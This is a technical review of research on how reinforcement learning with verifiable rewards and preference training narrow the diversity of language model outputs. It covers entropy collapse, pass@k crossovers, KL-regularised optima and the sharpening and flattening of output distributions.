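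The first theorem, on selection bias, is that correct outputs with a higher starting probability are at least as likely to gain probability from training as other correct outputs. This follows from the formula for the optimum, which multiplies the probability of a correct output by e^(1/β)/Z if it is in the sample and by 1/Z if it is not, the same factor as for a wrong output. In the running example, again with β = 0.5, if the sample contains the first two correct solutions but not the third, the first two rise to 0.57 and 0.29 and the third falls from 0.05 to 0.013. If the sample had included the third, it would have risen to 0.09.

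The second theorem, on reinforcement bias, assumes that the sample includes every correct output. Each correct output's probability then rises in proportion to its starting probability. In the example, the three gains are 0.23, 0.11 and 0.04, the same 6:3:1 ratio as the starting probabilities.

*Differential Smoothing* presents the two biases as joint causes of collapse, but the second causes none by the paper's own measure. It raises the probabilities of correct outputs in proportion to their starting values, which leaves their relative proportions unchanged. The measure, a normalised variance over correct outputs, equals the negative of correct-mode diversity if each output counts as its own mode, so it doesn't change either. All the narrowing among correct solutions in this framework comes from correct solutions that the sample missed, and it would vanish with a large enough sample, unlike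 the unequal logit pushes.

### Does a KL penalty prevent the narrowing?

In principle, a KL penalty can stop the runaway process. The penalised objective has a single maximum, where correct solutions keep their starting proportions, and exact gradient ascent would eventually reach it. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds with or without KL regularisation, "as long as the objective remains expected return", but the penalty changes the objective, so that condition is not met. They also say, more carefully, that the penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse but needs tuning to do so.

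Many RLVR runs have no such penalty. Lochab and colleagues set β to zero throughout. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also set it to zero by default in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. When they tried a penalty, it kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

The optimum can also be narrow in its own right. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues gave a 2026 paper the title *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*, and the formula for the optimum shows how that can be true. The ratio between two outputs at the optimum is

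π\*(i)/π\*(j) = [π_base(i)/π_base(j)] × e^((r_i − r_j)/β).

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the starting ratio does not change. A model that starts out preferring one correct solution to another by 1,000 to 1 will still do so after perfect training. This agrees with the indifference result, since equal rewards do not even out the solutions. The penalty makes the starting mixture of correct solutions the only optimum, whereas without it every mixture of them is equally good.

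When two answers receive different rewards, optimizing the objective itself shifts probability toward the higher-reward answer. With β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^10, or about 22,000. Correct answers all receive the same reward under a pure right-or-wrong scheme, but their rewards differ when a learned model scores the outputs or when the reward includes a small term for length or format.

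*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the optimum gives every output a probability above zero if the starting model does, and describes this as avoiding mode collapse. The guarantee is too weak for anyone who wants varied samples, because an output with a probability of one in a billion satisfies it but will almost never be sampled.

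### The variational account

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning–Creativity Trade-off*, try to fit several training methods into one theory. They treat training as a flow of probability between complete outputs, in which an output's share grows when its score φ is above the average. For two outputs i and j, the logarithm of their ratio changes at the rate

(φ_i − φ_j) − ε log(p_i/p_j),

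where ε is the strength of any entropy bonus. The first term is selection and the second pulls the two probabilities together. When ε is close to zero, the score difference decides what happens, and it depends on the method:

- **STaR** fine-tunes a model repeatedly on its own correct answers. The score difference between two correct outputs is (p_i − p_j) divided by the total probability of correct outputs. The likelier one therefore pulls ahead until it takes everything.
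- **GRPO** gives all correct outputs the same score, so their ratios stay constant on average. Nothing restores a ratio once noise has disturbed it, and random variation between batches eventually leaves only a few solutions.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. The less likely of two preferred outputs gets the higher score, so their probabilities tend to even out. This may only produce many versions of the same idea.

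The GRPO prediction conflicts with the theorem of Sinha and colleagues, in which the ratios diverge even without noise, because the two assume different kinds of update. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar measure distance between distributions in a way that cancels the factor p_i in the gradient, as natural policy gradient does. Cui and colleagues note that language-model training rarely uses that algorithm because it requires too much computation. An ordinary gradient on the logits keeps the factor. The theorem of Sinha and colleagues is therefore probably closer to practice, although real models differ from both accounts because their parameters are shared.

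The two accounts also differ on which solution takes over. Under pure drift, a solution's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so solutions that start with 30% of the probability on correct answers would take over on about 30% of problems. If feedback makes the probability ratios diverge, the solution that was most probable in the starting model should nearly always take over. Larger batches would slow drift by reducing the noise, but they wouldn't remove the feedback.

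The STaR prediction is also open to doubt. A model that perfectly fitted its own correct answers would produce only those answers, in the same relative proportions as before. Rath and colleagues found less varied wording in GRPO's correct solutions, which is also evidence against the predicted order, but weak evidence because wording is a poor guide to strategy.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar prove that a stable and diverse outcome exists if the objective also rewards diversity. They add an entropy term and a term that penalises probability on outputs similar to each other. If the resulting objective is strictly concave, training converges to a single distribution in which every output keeps some probability. A positive entropy weight makes the objective strictly concave when the similarity measure is positive semi-definite. The proof also assumes that the set of outputs is finite, rewards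 are bounded and every output starts with some probability.

As with the KL optimum, keeping every output above zero does not make the result useful. If the similarity penalty applies only to correct outputs, the probability of one wrong output relative to one correct output settles at about

e^(−(1 − s)/ε),

where s is the strength of the similarity penalty on that correct output. The penalty must stay below 1, the value of being right, or wrong outputs become the likelier ones. With s = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the ratio is about 0.0009. That looks safe until one counts the outputs. If there were a million wrong texts for each correct one, the wrong texts together would be about 900 times as likely. (The formula leaves out the KL penalty, which would hold back text that the starting model finds improbable.) An entropy bonus strong enough to even out the correct solutions can easily let the errors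 back in.

### Entropy as a price for accuracy

Cui and colleagues measured the same narrowing using token entropy. They trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code, without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. Entropy fell steeply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. In runs of 2,400 updates, the first 200 accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain on average.

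One curve fitted all the runs:

R = −a × e^H + b,

where R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. With made-up values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, accuracy is 0.23 at an entropy of 1, 0.34 at 0.5 and 0.40 at zero. The last figure, b − a, is a ceiling, because entropy cannot go below zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. GRPO and two other algorithms followed the same curve on the 7B model.

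Their explanation is an equation for the change in entropy after one update. For a softmax model it is approximately

−η × Cov(log p, p × A),

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage and Cov is the covariance over the model's options. Entropy falls when the options that gain are mostly those that were already likely. Rewarding a rare option does the opposite. The dividing line is a probability of e^(−H), which is about 0.10 in the three-solution example. Pushing up the solution at 0.30 lowers the entropy, and pushing up the one at 0.05 raises it.

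In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout and closely followed the loss of entropy. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's preferred answers are usually right. It averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%, so a very small number of tokens caused much of the entropy loss.

The constants a and b also vary with model size. Across five Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B, both changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Cui and colleagues expected this, reasoning that larger models should convert entropy into accuracy more efficiently and reach higher scores. The smooth trend doesn't support an abrupt reversal between 4B and 8B, but it doesn't rule one out, because these fits describe token entropy and accuracy, not the variety of correct solutions.

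Some of the entropy loss that the law describes as a trade-off may only be the removal of errors. In the three-solution example, a perfect filter alone would cut the entropy over complete outputs from 2.29 to 0.90.

Reinforcement learning can also raise accuracy without a lasting drop in entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with an entropy bonus that applied only when entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition kept rising, eventually exceeding that of an ordinary GRPO run, in which entropy had collapsed and accuracy had levelled off early.

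This doesn't contradict the fitted curve, which covers runs without intervention and which Cui and colleagues say isn't universal. They too got higher accuracy with higher entropy, by restraining the few tokens with the largest covariance. The average gain over GRPO was 2.0 percentage points for a 7B model and 6.4 for a 32B one, so the larger model seems to have lost more to the collapse. The two experiments show that a model can gain accuracy without giving up entropy.

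The relation between entropy and accuracy also depended on the task. Jin and colleagues trained on mathematics alone and found that, over the course of training, the two had a rank correlation of +0.42 on AIME 2024, −0.89 on a coding benchmark and +0.63 on an instruction-following test.

Jin and colleagues traced the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which fits the account that likely solutions reinforce themselves. The limit on how far each update can move a token's probability makes this worse. With a limit of 20%, a rewarded token at a probability of 0.01 gets no further push from a batch once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.90 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit holds back only the less likely tokens. Raising the limit to 28% made entropy rise during training. But entropy still fell when they removed the limit, so it cannot be the only cause.

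## Does reinforcement learning remove good alternatives or only errors?

Experiments often find that reinforcement learning removes more than errors. Given hundreds of attempts, trained models usually solve fewer of the hardest problems than their starting models do. If training removed only errors, a trained model would be at least as likely as its starting model to solve every problem, however many attempts it had. The evidence is more mixed on whether trained models also lose alternative solutions to problems they can already solve.

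### The pass@k crossover

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pass@k before and after RLVR. For mathematics, it mainly used public models that other groups had trained with GRPO from Qwen2.5 base models (7B, 14B and 32B) and from Llama 3.1 8B. It also tested 7B and 14B models trained on programming, and a 7B model trained on geometry problems with images. The models typically answered each problem 128 to 1,024 times.

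With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their starting models, but the starting models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32B starting model was about nine points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one batch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the starting model had solved, and solved one that the starting model had not.

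They also ran GRPO themselves on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 olympiad-level problems for training and 821 for testing.

| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, the first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8 points. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. A comparison of two models can therefore depend heavily on when each training run stopped.

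The crossover is also less consistent than Yue and colleagues suggest. Three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared ended slightly above the starting model's pass@256 on the same test problems, and all six did on MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems.

### What a crossover proves

On a single problem, pass@k always rises with the probability of a correct output, so two models' pass@k curves for that problem can never cross. Curves averaged over problems can cross, but only if training raised the probability of a correct output on some problems and lowered it on others. Removing only errors would never lower that probability, so a real crossover shows that training removed correct outputs as well.

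Suppose training raises the chance of a correct output from 30% to 90% on half of a benchmark's problems and lowers it from 2% to 0.2% on the other half. Average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45, but the trained model has the higher average pass@k only up to k = 6. At k = 256, it scores 0.70, while the original model scores more than 0.99.

With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the trained model in this example would still solve 87% of the harder half. The crossover doesn't show how many different solutions the model has kept for the easier half, because pass@k doesn't measure that.

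Lucky guesses could also produce a crossover. The starting model gives more varied answers, so it has more chances to reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions that reached the correct answer on problems the models solved less than 5% of the time. On grade-school problems, the starting model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, the counts were five of six for the starting model and four of six for the trained model. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the crossover, though the AIME check is very small.

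Lower randomness explains only part of the trained model's lower pass@k. Raising its temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's improved pass@k slightly, but it still trailed the starting model. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. With a coefficient this small, the reward still almost entirely determines what the model learns, which explains why the penalty didn't help but not why it lowered pass@128.

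### Lost variety on problems that training never solved

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found a similar loss on the training problems themselves. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO and tracked how many problems each model had solved at least once as training progressed. For comparison, they drew the same number of samples from the untrained models. The models being trained solved new problems faster at first, but the untrained models eventually solved more in total.

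This is odd, because GRPO gets no training signal from a problem whose answers are all wrong. If training on one problem had no effect on the others, the model would answer each unsolved problem exactly as before until it produced a correct answer, so it would keep pace with the untrained model. It fell behind, so updates on solved problems must have changed how the model answered the unsolved ones.

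The number of different final answers fits this explanation. On problems with no correct answer so far, the models in training had tried fewer different answers than the untrained models had. Song and colleagues call this the "transfer of diversity degradation". (The comparison is a bit loose, because the trained and untrained models had different sets of unsolved problems.)

The answers lost here were presumably all wrong or untried, so a measure of diversity among correct outputs would miss the loss. The loss can still matter on a hard problem, because a model that keeps returning to the same few wrong answers is less likely to reach the right one. The result is also direct evidence that narrowing spreads through shared parameters.

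### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Most released models are trained to imitate example answers before reinforcement learning, so differences between a finished model and its base model may come from either stage. Karouzos and colleagues separated the stages by using Olmo 3, whose developers published a checkpoint after each one. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt from each checkpoint at temperature 0.6 and measured diversity mainly by the average embedding distance between outputs.

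The checkpoints come from three lines of training that start from the same base model. In the Think line, the model learned to imitate about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, then went through DPO (training on preferred and rejected answers) and reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO that has no KL penalty. The Instruct line started from the Think model after its imitation stage. That model learned to imitate direct answers from a wider range of sources, then went through its own DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or lengths of training.

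| Line | Change after imitation | Change after DPO | Change after reinforcement learning | Base diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

*Changes are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.*

Imitation caused most of the loss of diversity in the Think line, and reinforcement learning restored a little. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to narrow training data, because the two related teachers write in similar ways. The Instruct line supports this explanation. The −38 for its imitation stage is measured against the base model, but that stage started from the Think model, which had already lost 62%, so imitating more varied sources brought some diversity back. Retraining the narrowed model on other data might have had the same effect, and no experiment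 here changed only the number of teachers.

The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because these models had hardly improved, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its diversity. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the base model scored 56% and the six RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for the finished Think model.

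The clearest exception is a version trained for longer on code, the one case where reinforcement learning alone achieved a lot. It reached 66.5% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Its outputs as a whole were slightly more varied than the base model's (0.44 against 0.41), but its *correct* programs were more alike by two of three measures. The distance between them fell from 0.12 in the base model to 0.07, and from 0.17 to 0.12 when measured with an embedding model made for code. A comparison of the programs' structure showed almost no change, from 0.59 to 0.58.

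### How much of the Olmo 3 loss was errors?

Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check. For these, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice, once over all 16 outputs and once over only the correct ones, for problems with at least two correct outputs. If the loss of diversity came only from removing errors, diversity would fall among all outputs but not among the correct ones. The table gives both measures for the Instruct line. The last column is the fall among correct outputs divided by the fall among all outputs.

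| Task | All outputs: base → final | Correct outputs: base | Before reinforcement learning | Final | Share of loss remaining among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Competition algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.067 | 0.057 | 70% |
| Competition geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.082 | 0.087 | 60% |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 91% |
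| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058–0.059 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 10% |

On five of the six tasks, most of the loss of diversity came from narrowing among correct outputs, but on HumanEval nearly all of it came from removing errors. In the finished Think model, narrowing accounts for similar shares of the loss where the same calculation is possible, from 65% on MBPP to 95% on IFEval. Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat different shares in their text, including only 38% for MBPP, which their own measurements contradict. That 38% is probably the share due to removing errors.

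The HumanEval row is the least reliable, because the study reports the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another. On geometry, the base model is right 23% of the time, so it has two correct outputs mainly on the easier problems, and the "before" and "after" figures cover different problems. Embedding distance also reflects differences in phrasing, a weakness that ModeBench avoids.

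The split covers all three stages together, so we need the fourth and fifth columns to see the effect of reinforcement learning. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 51% to 71% on algebra and from 23% to 43% on geometry. Diversity among correct outputs fell slightly on algebra and rose slightly on geometry, which is close to what we would expect if reinforcement learning removed only errors. In the Think line, diversity among correct outputs stayed roughly level or rose during reinforcement learning on every task with figures for both checkpoints.

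The Instruct line showed the opposite pattern on GSM8K. During reinforcement learning, accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, but diversity among correct outputs fell from 0.137 to 0.074, which removing errors can't explain. DPO had just raised this diversity from 0.098, so part of the drop reversed DPO's effect, but diversity ended well below its level before DPO. The model already solved most of these problems, so perhaps training could do little more than favour one way of writing the solution.

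Karouzos and colleagues argue that diversity among correct outputs also determines how much a model gains from majority voting. On algebra, RL-Zero-Math and the Think model with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time. Voting over 16 answers added 15 points for RL-Zero-Math and 7 for the Think model, and RL-Zero-Math had twice the diversity among its correct outputs. But voting counts only final answers, so it makes no difference how varied the correct derivations are. The correct answer wins more easily when the errors are scattered over many different answers.

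### Switching off the reasoning

A Think model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer, and that format might make the answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer. Accuracy fell from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 51% to 20% on geometry. Diversity did not recover, moving from 0.051 to 0.052 on GSM8K and falling from 0.122 to 0.089 on geometry.

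They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that diversity does not recover on any task when reasoning is turned off. This seems right for mathematics and code, but their figures for summarisation contradict it. Diversity rose a lot on all three summarisation tasks, and on one it went from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse. On that same task, the share that a judging model preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 12.5%, so part of the recovered variety was probably bad summaries.

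The models had learned to reason before answering, so the test put them in an unfamiliar situation. The study also deleted the reasoning before measuring diversity, so it counted outputs with the same written solution as alike even when the reasoning differed. Some variety in the reasoning may therefore have survived without being measured.

### GRPO against training on the model's own answers

Rath and colleagues compared GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct answers, so neither method used another model's text. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, used 1,500 GSM8K problems that it solved some of the time, and ran each method with three random seeds.

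GRPO lowered both token entropy and answer entropy in all three runs, while fine-tuning raised both. Pass@k at larger k showed almost no difference.

| Measure | GRPO | Fine-tuning on own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy | −0.055 | +0.028 |
| Change in answer entropy | −0.164 | +0.091 |
| pass@1 | 0.634 | 0.571 |
| pass@8 | 0.914 | 0.910 |
| pass@32 | 0.969 | 0.972 |

Pass@32 would not reveal a difference in lost diversity between the two methods, because pass@k can stay the same even when the output distribution changes a lot. This is the reverse of the crossover problem.

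The best evidence here that reinforcement learning removes good alternatives is that GRPO's correct solutions vary less in wording than the fine-tuned model's. That result comes from only two of the three runs, because a logging fault overwrote the data from the other. Rath and colleagues also report no such figure for the starting model, so GRPO may have made correct solutions less varied, or fine-tuning may have made them more varied.

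They did include the starting model in a test on 100 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, where it scored above both methods at every k from 1 to 16. Fine-tuning was 3 to 3.5 points behind it up to k = 4. GRPO's deficit grew from 0.7 points at k = 1 to 3.7 at k = 16. That is within the margin of error, but Yue and colleagues also found a deficit that grew with k in larger models.

### Is reinforcement learning only sharpening?

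Yue and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their results, that every reasoning path a trained model uses already exists in its starting model. Besides measuring the overlap in solved problems, they found that the starting model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, much as it did to its own most typical outputs. We would expect this if training had mainly made already likely solutions more likely. But the test used 16 solutions to each of two problems, which is far too few to support a claim about every reasoning path. "Exists" is also vague, since a language model gives some probability to almost any text. The claim is more useful if it is limited to what a model can produce within a realistic number of attempts.

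Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested sharpening directly as a training objective. They kept the reinforcement learning procedure the same and changed what it rewarded. In one version, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, as usual. In another, it was the log-probability that the original model gave to the output, so the model learned to write whatever it already considered likely. They trained two 3B models and a 4B model on mathematics. These are Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's scores on MATH-500:

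| Reward | Output length during training | Score with early stopping | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's log-probability | Free | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Original model's log-probability | Fixed | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| Correct answer | Free | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| Correct answer | Fixed | 65.8% | 65.8% |

Sharpening improved the model at first, but its performance then collapsed. The reward kept rising, so the problem was the objective, not the optimisation. Shorter texts are more probable, so the model learned to write very short ones. The collapse mostly disappeared when Mittal and colleagues made every training output the same length.

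After controlling for length, the correct-answer reward beat sharpening by 2.7 points with early stopping and 5.8 at the end of training. This advantage is real but not huge, and on easy problems sharpening captures much of the gain. Sharpening's limits were clearer on recent competition problems with the 4B model, where two methods that sharpen only during sampling did worse than ordinary sampling, while the correct-answer reward did best. This makes sense because a model's most likely answer to a hard problem is more often wrong, and only the correct-answer reward checks whether it is right.

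Mittal and colleagues also tried combining the correct-answer reward with a pull towards the sharpened distribution. Putting more weight on the reward improved accuracy and made training more stable. Adding a little sharpening (an exponent of 1.25) sometimes helped slightly on the hardest problems.

These experiments show that RLVR differs from making a model more confident, but not that it teaches the model anything it could not already do. Deleting every wrong output would also beat sharpening, without adding any new solutions. People who call reinforcement learning "just sharpening" often mean the weaker claim that it only makes existing correct outputs more frequent, and comparing pass@1 can't confirm or rule out that claim.

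Their pass@k results are more relevant. For the 4B model, the correct-answer reward improved pass@k at the values of k they tried, with no sign of the loss that Yue and colleagues found. The starting model had already been through extensive post-training, so it may have had less coverage to lose.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim against a fixed boundary. GRPO learns nothing from a problem the model always fails, so their method first samples 256 answers per problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solves. It then fine-tunes the model on a stronger teacher model's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, and runs GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeat this cycle three times.

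On five models of 7B or 8B, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. By their count, 226 of 538 previously unsolved cases became solvable within 256 attempts. (The same totals imply that about 38 solvable cases became unsolved, so even this method lost something.)

The average for ordinary RLVR combines large gains and large losses. RLVR cut the Llama model's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, but raised Qwen3-8B's on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the curriculum produced. Loss of coverage is therefore common but not inevitable, and results can differ between models of nearly the same size trained with the same algorithm.

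Some of the starting scores look too low, however. Qwen3-8B solved only 20.3% of MATH-500 problems on the first attempt, and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved 15.2%, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. Cai and colleagues reported 17.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, about half the 34.5% that Yue and colleagues measured. Perhaps the models reached the output length limit before finishing, or the checker failed to read their answers. In that case, part of the gain from reinforcement learning would come from learning to finish answers and put them in the expected format.

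The teacher's solutions also make the result hard to interpret. The main comparison has no model that received them without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate their effect from that of reinforcement learning. Twenty solutions per round is very little data, but Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's reasoning can raise pass@k at every k without reinforcement learning. The curriculum result is good evidence that a training process that includes reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves in 256 attempts, but much weaker evidence that the new solutions came from reinforcement learning.

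## Why can reasoning improve while creative range shrinks?

Concentrating a model's probability on a few outputs can improve its reasoning while shrinking its creative range. A mathematics problem usually has one accepted answer, so a model scores higher by giving that answer more often. A request for a story has many good responses, so a model is less useful if it keeps writing the same one.

Suppose a model has seven possible responses to a prompt, one with probability 0.4 and six with probability 0.1 each. If the prompt is a mathematics problem and only the most likely response is right, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises accuracy from 40% to 73%. If the prompt asks for a story premise and all seven responses are equally good, the same change does not improve quality, and it reduces the average number of different premises in five attempts from 3.4 to 2.2.

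Mathematics problems can also have several good derivations, and a model can lose these during training. But most benchmarks grade only the final answer, so this loss rarely lowers scores, whereas a story has no final answer separate from its text.

### One exponent, two directions

PowerFlow, a training method from Chen and colleagues, is the most direct test of this idea because it can either sharpen or flatten a model. It trains the model towards the power distribution with exponent α, and the value of α determines which effect it has. The training uses no correct answers or human ratings.

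To keep sharpening from shortening the outputs, PowerFlow divides each output's weight by a learned number Z′ once for every token:

p(y)^α / Z′^|y|,

where |y| is the output's length in tokens. If every token has probability 0.9 and α is 4, each extra token multiplies the uncorrected weight by 0.66, and a Z′ of 0.66 would cancel that exactly. Outputs of equal length keep the ratios that the power distribution gives them. On a 1.5B mathematics model, average accuracy fell to about zero without the correction and reached 33.5% with it.

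For reasoning, Chen and colleagues set α to 4 and trained on 18,000 mathematics questions. They tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, with 16 samples per problem. PowerFlow raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 24.95% to 42.17%. GRPO, which unlike PowerFlow used the correct answers, reached 42.38%, a difference within sampling error. On three smaller models, PowerFlow beat GRPO by 0.5 to 1.7 points.

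Some of this gain comes from formatting. PowerFlow also penalises outputs that don't put the final answer in a box, where the marking program looks for it. Training with this penalty but no sharpening (α = 1) raised the 7B model's score to 36.22%, about two thirds of the full gain. The remaining six points confirm that some of the improvement comes from sharpening, though Chen and colleagues take them as confirmation that sharpening, rather than formatting, explains the improvement. The two effects also overlap. On the 1.5B model, sharpening without the penalty achieved nearly the full gain, presumably because it also made the model box its answers more often.

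Mathematical solutions seemed no less varied after sharpening with PowerFlow than after training with GRPO. A language model rated the variety of approaches in 16 attempts at each AIME problem on a scale from 1 to 5, and PowerFlow averaged 4.05 against 3.93 for GRPO. Chen and colleagues credit the power distribution, which keeps the original ranking of solutions. This explanation is weak, because sharpening still widens the gaps in probability between solutions. The rating also covered wrong attempts. On a set of olympiad problems, the starting model caught up with both trained models as the number of attempts grew towards 256.

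The creative writing experiments used an α of 0.5 and started from four post-trained models. The models were trained on 300 prompts for poems, stories and jokes and tested on 200 others, with 30 responses per prompt. The main measure of diversity was the average embedding distance between responses. A language model, Qwen3-plus, scored the quality of each response on criteria such as imagery and emotional engagement for poems and stories, and humour and relevance for jokes.

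| Model | Post-trained | Post-trained, higher temperature | Flattened by PowerFlow | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.229 / 0.495 | 0.293 / 0.484 | 0.331 / 0.514 | 0.258 / 0.419 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.208 / 0.565 | 0.236 / 0.565 | 0.251 / 0.576 | 0.236 / 0.498 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.193 / 0.618 | 0.224 / 0.597 | 0.222 / 0.630 | 0.320 / 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.190 / 0.615 | 0.215 / 0.607 | 0.217 / 0.654 | 0.234 / 0.534 |

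*Each cell gives diversity, then quality, averaged over the three kinds of writing.*

Flattening raised both diversity and quality in all four models. On the last two, a higher temperature added about as much diversity, so PowerFlow's advantage there was mostly in quality. The gain in quality is surprising, because flattening moves probability towards less likely texts. Perhaps the most likely texts were duller. Flattening may also have raised the quality scores directly, because the first of the judge's ten criteria for poems and stories was "Surprising and Creative".

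Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gives the most useful comparison, because Chen and colleagues trained it both to sharpen and to flatten its output distribution. Sharpening with α = 2, their setting for post-trained models, raised its average reasoning score from 17.1% to 22.9%. Flattening made its writing more varied and slightly better. The original distribution was too spread out for mathematics and too concentrated for creative writing.

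Flattening is unlikely to help a base model. Base models already give a lot of probability to incoherent text, and they score lowest for quality in every row of the table. Flattening would make that text even more likely, as high temperatures do. Post-training makes much of this text so unlikely that it stays rare after moderate flattening. For example, if a bad text is a million times less likely than a good one, taking the square root of both probabilities still leaves it a thousand times less likely.

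### Why preference training favours the typical

If post-trained models produce too narrow a range of outputs for creative writing, the preferences of human raters may be part of the cause. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning uses its predictions as the reward. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have encountered before and to judge easily read text as truer and better. So when two responses are equally good, raters will tend to choose the more conventional one, which the paper calls typicality bias.

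They write the reward as true quality plus a bonus for familiarity, using the base model's probability p(y) as a stand-in for how familiar a text is:

r(y) = r_true(y) + w log p(y),

where w is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best distribution under a KL penalty gives

π\*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + w/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. The exponent on p(y) is above 1 whenever w is above zero. Among responses of equal quality, ideal preference training therefore sharpens the base model. If w equals β, for example, the exponent is 2.

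In the formula, the quality term can outweigh familiarity when a question has a clearly best answer, so the bias does little harm there. But when many jokes are about equally funny, familiarity decides between them. Flattening with an α of 0.5 would exactly cancel an exponent of 2, but it would also halve the quality term in the exponent.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more likely one more helpful. The estimates of w were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models, and both were highly statistically significant.

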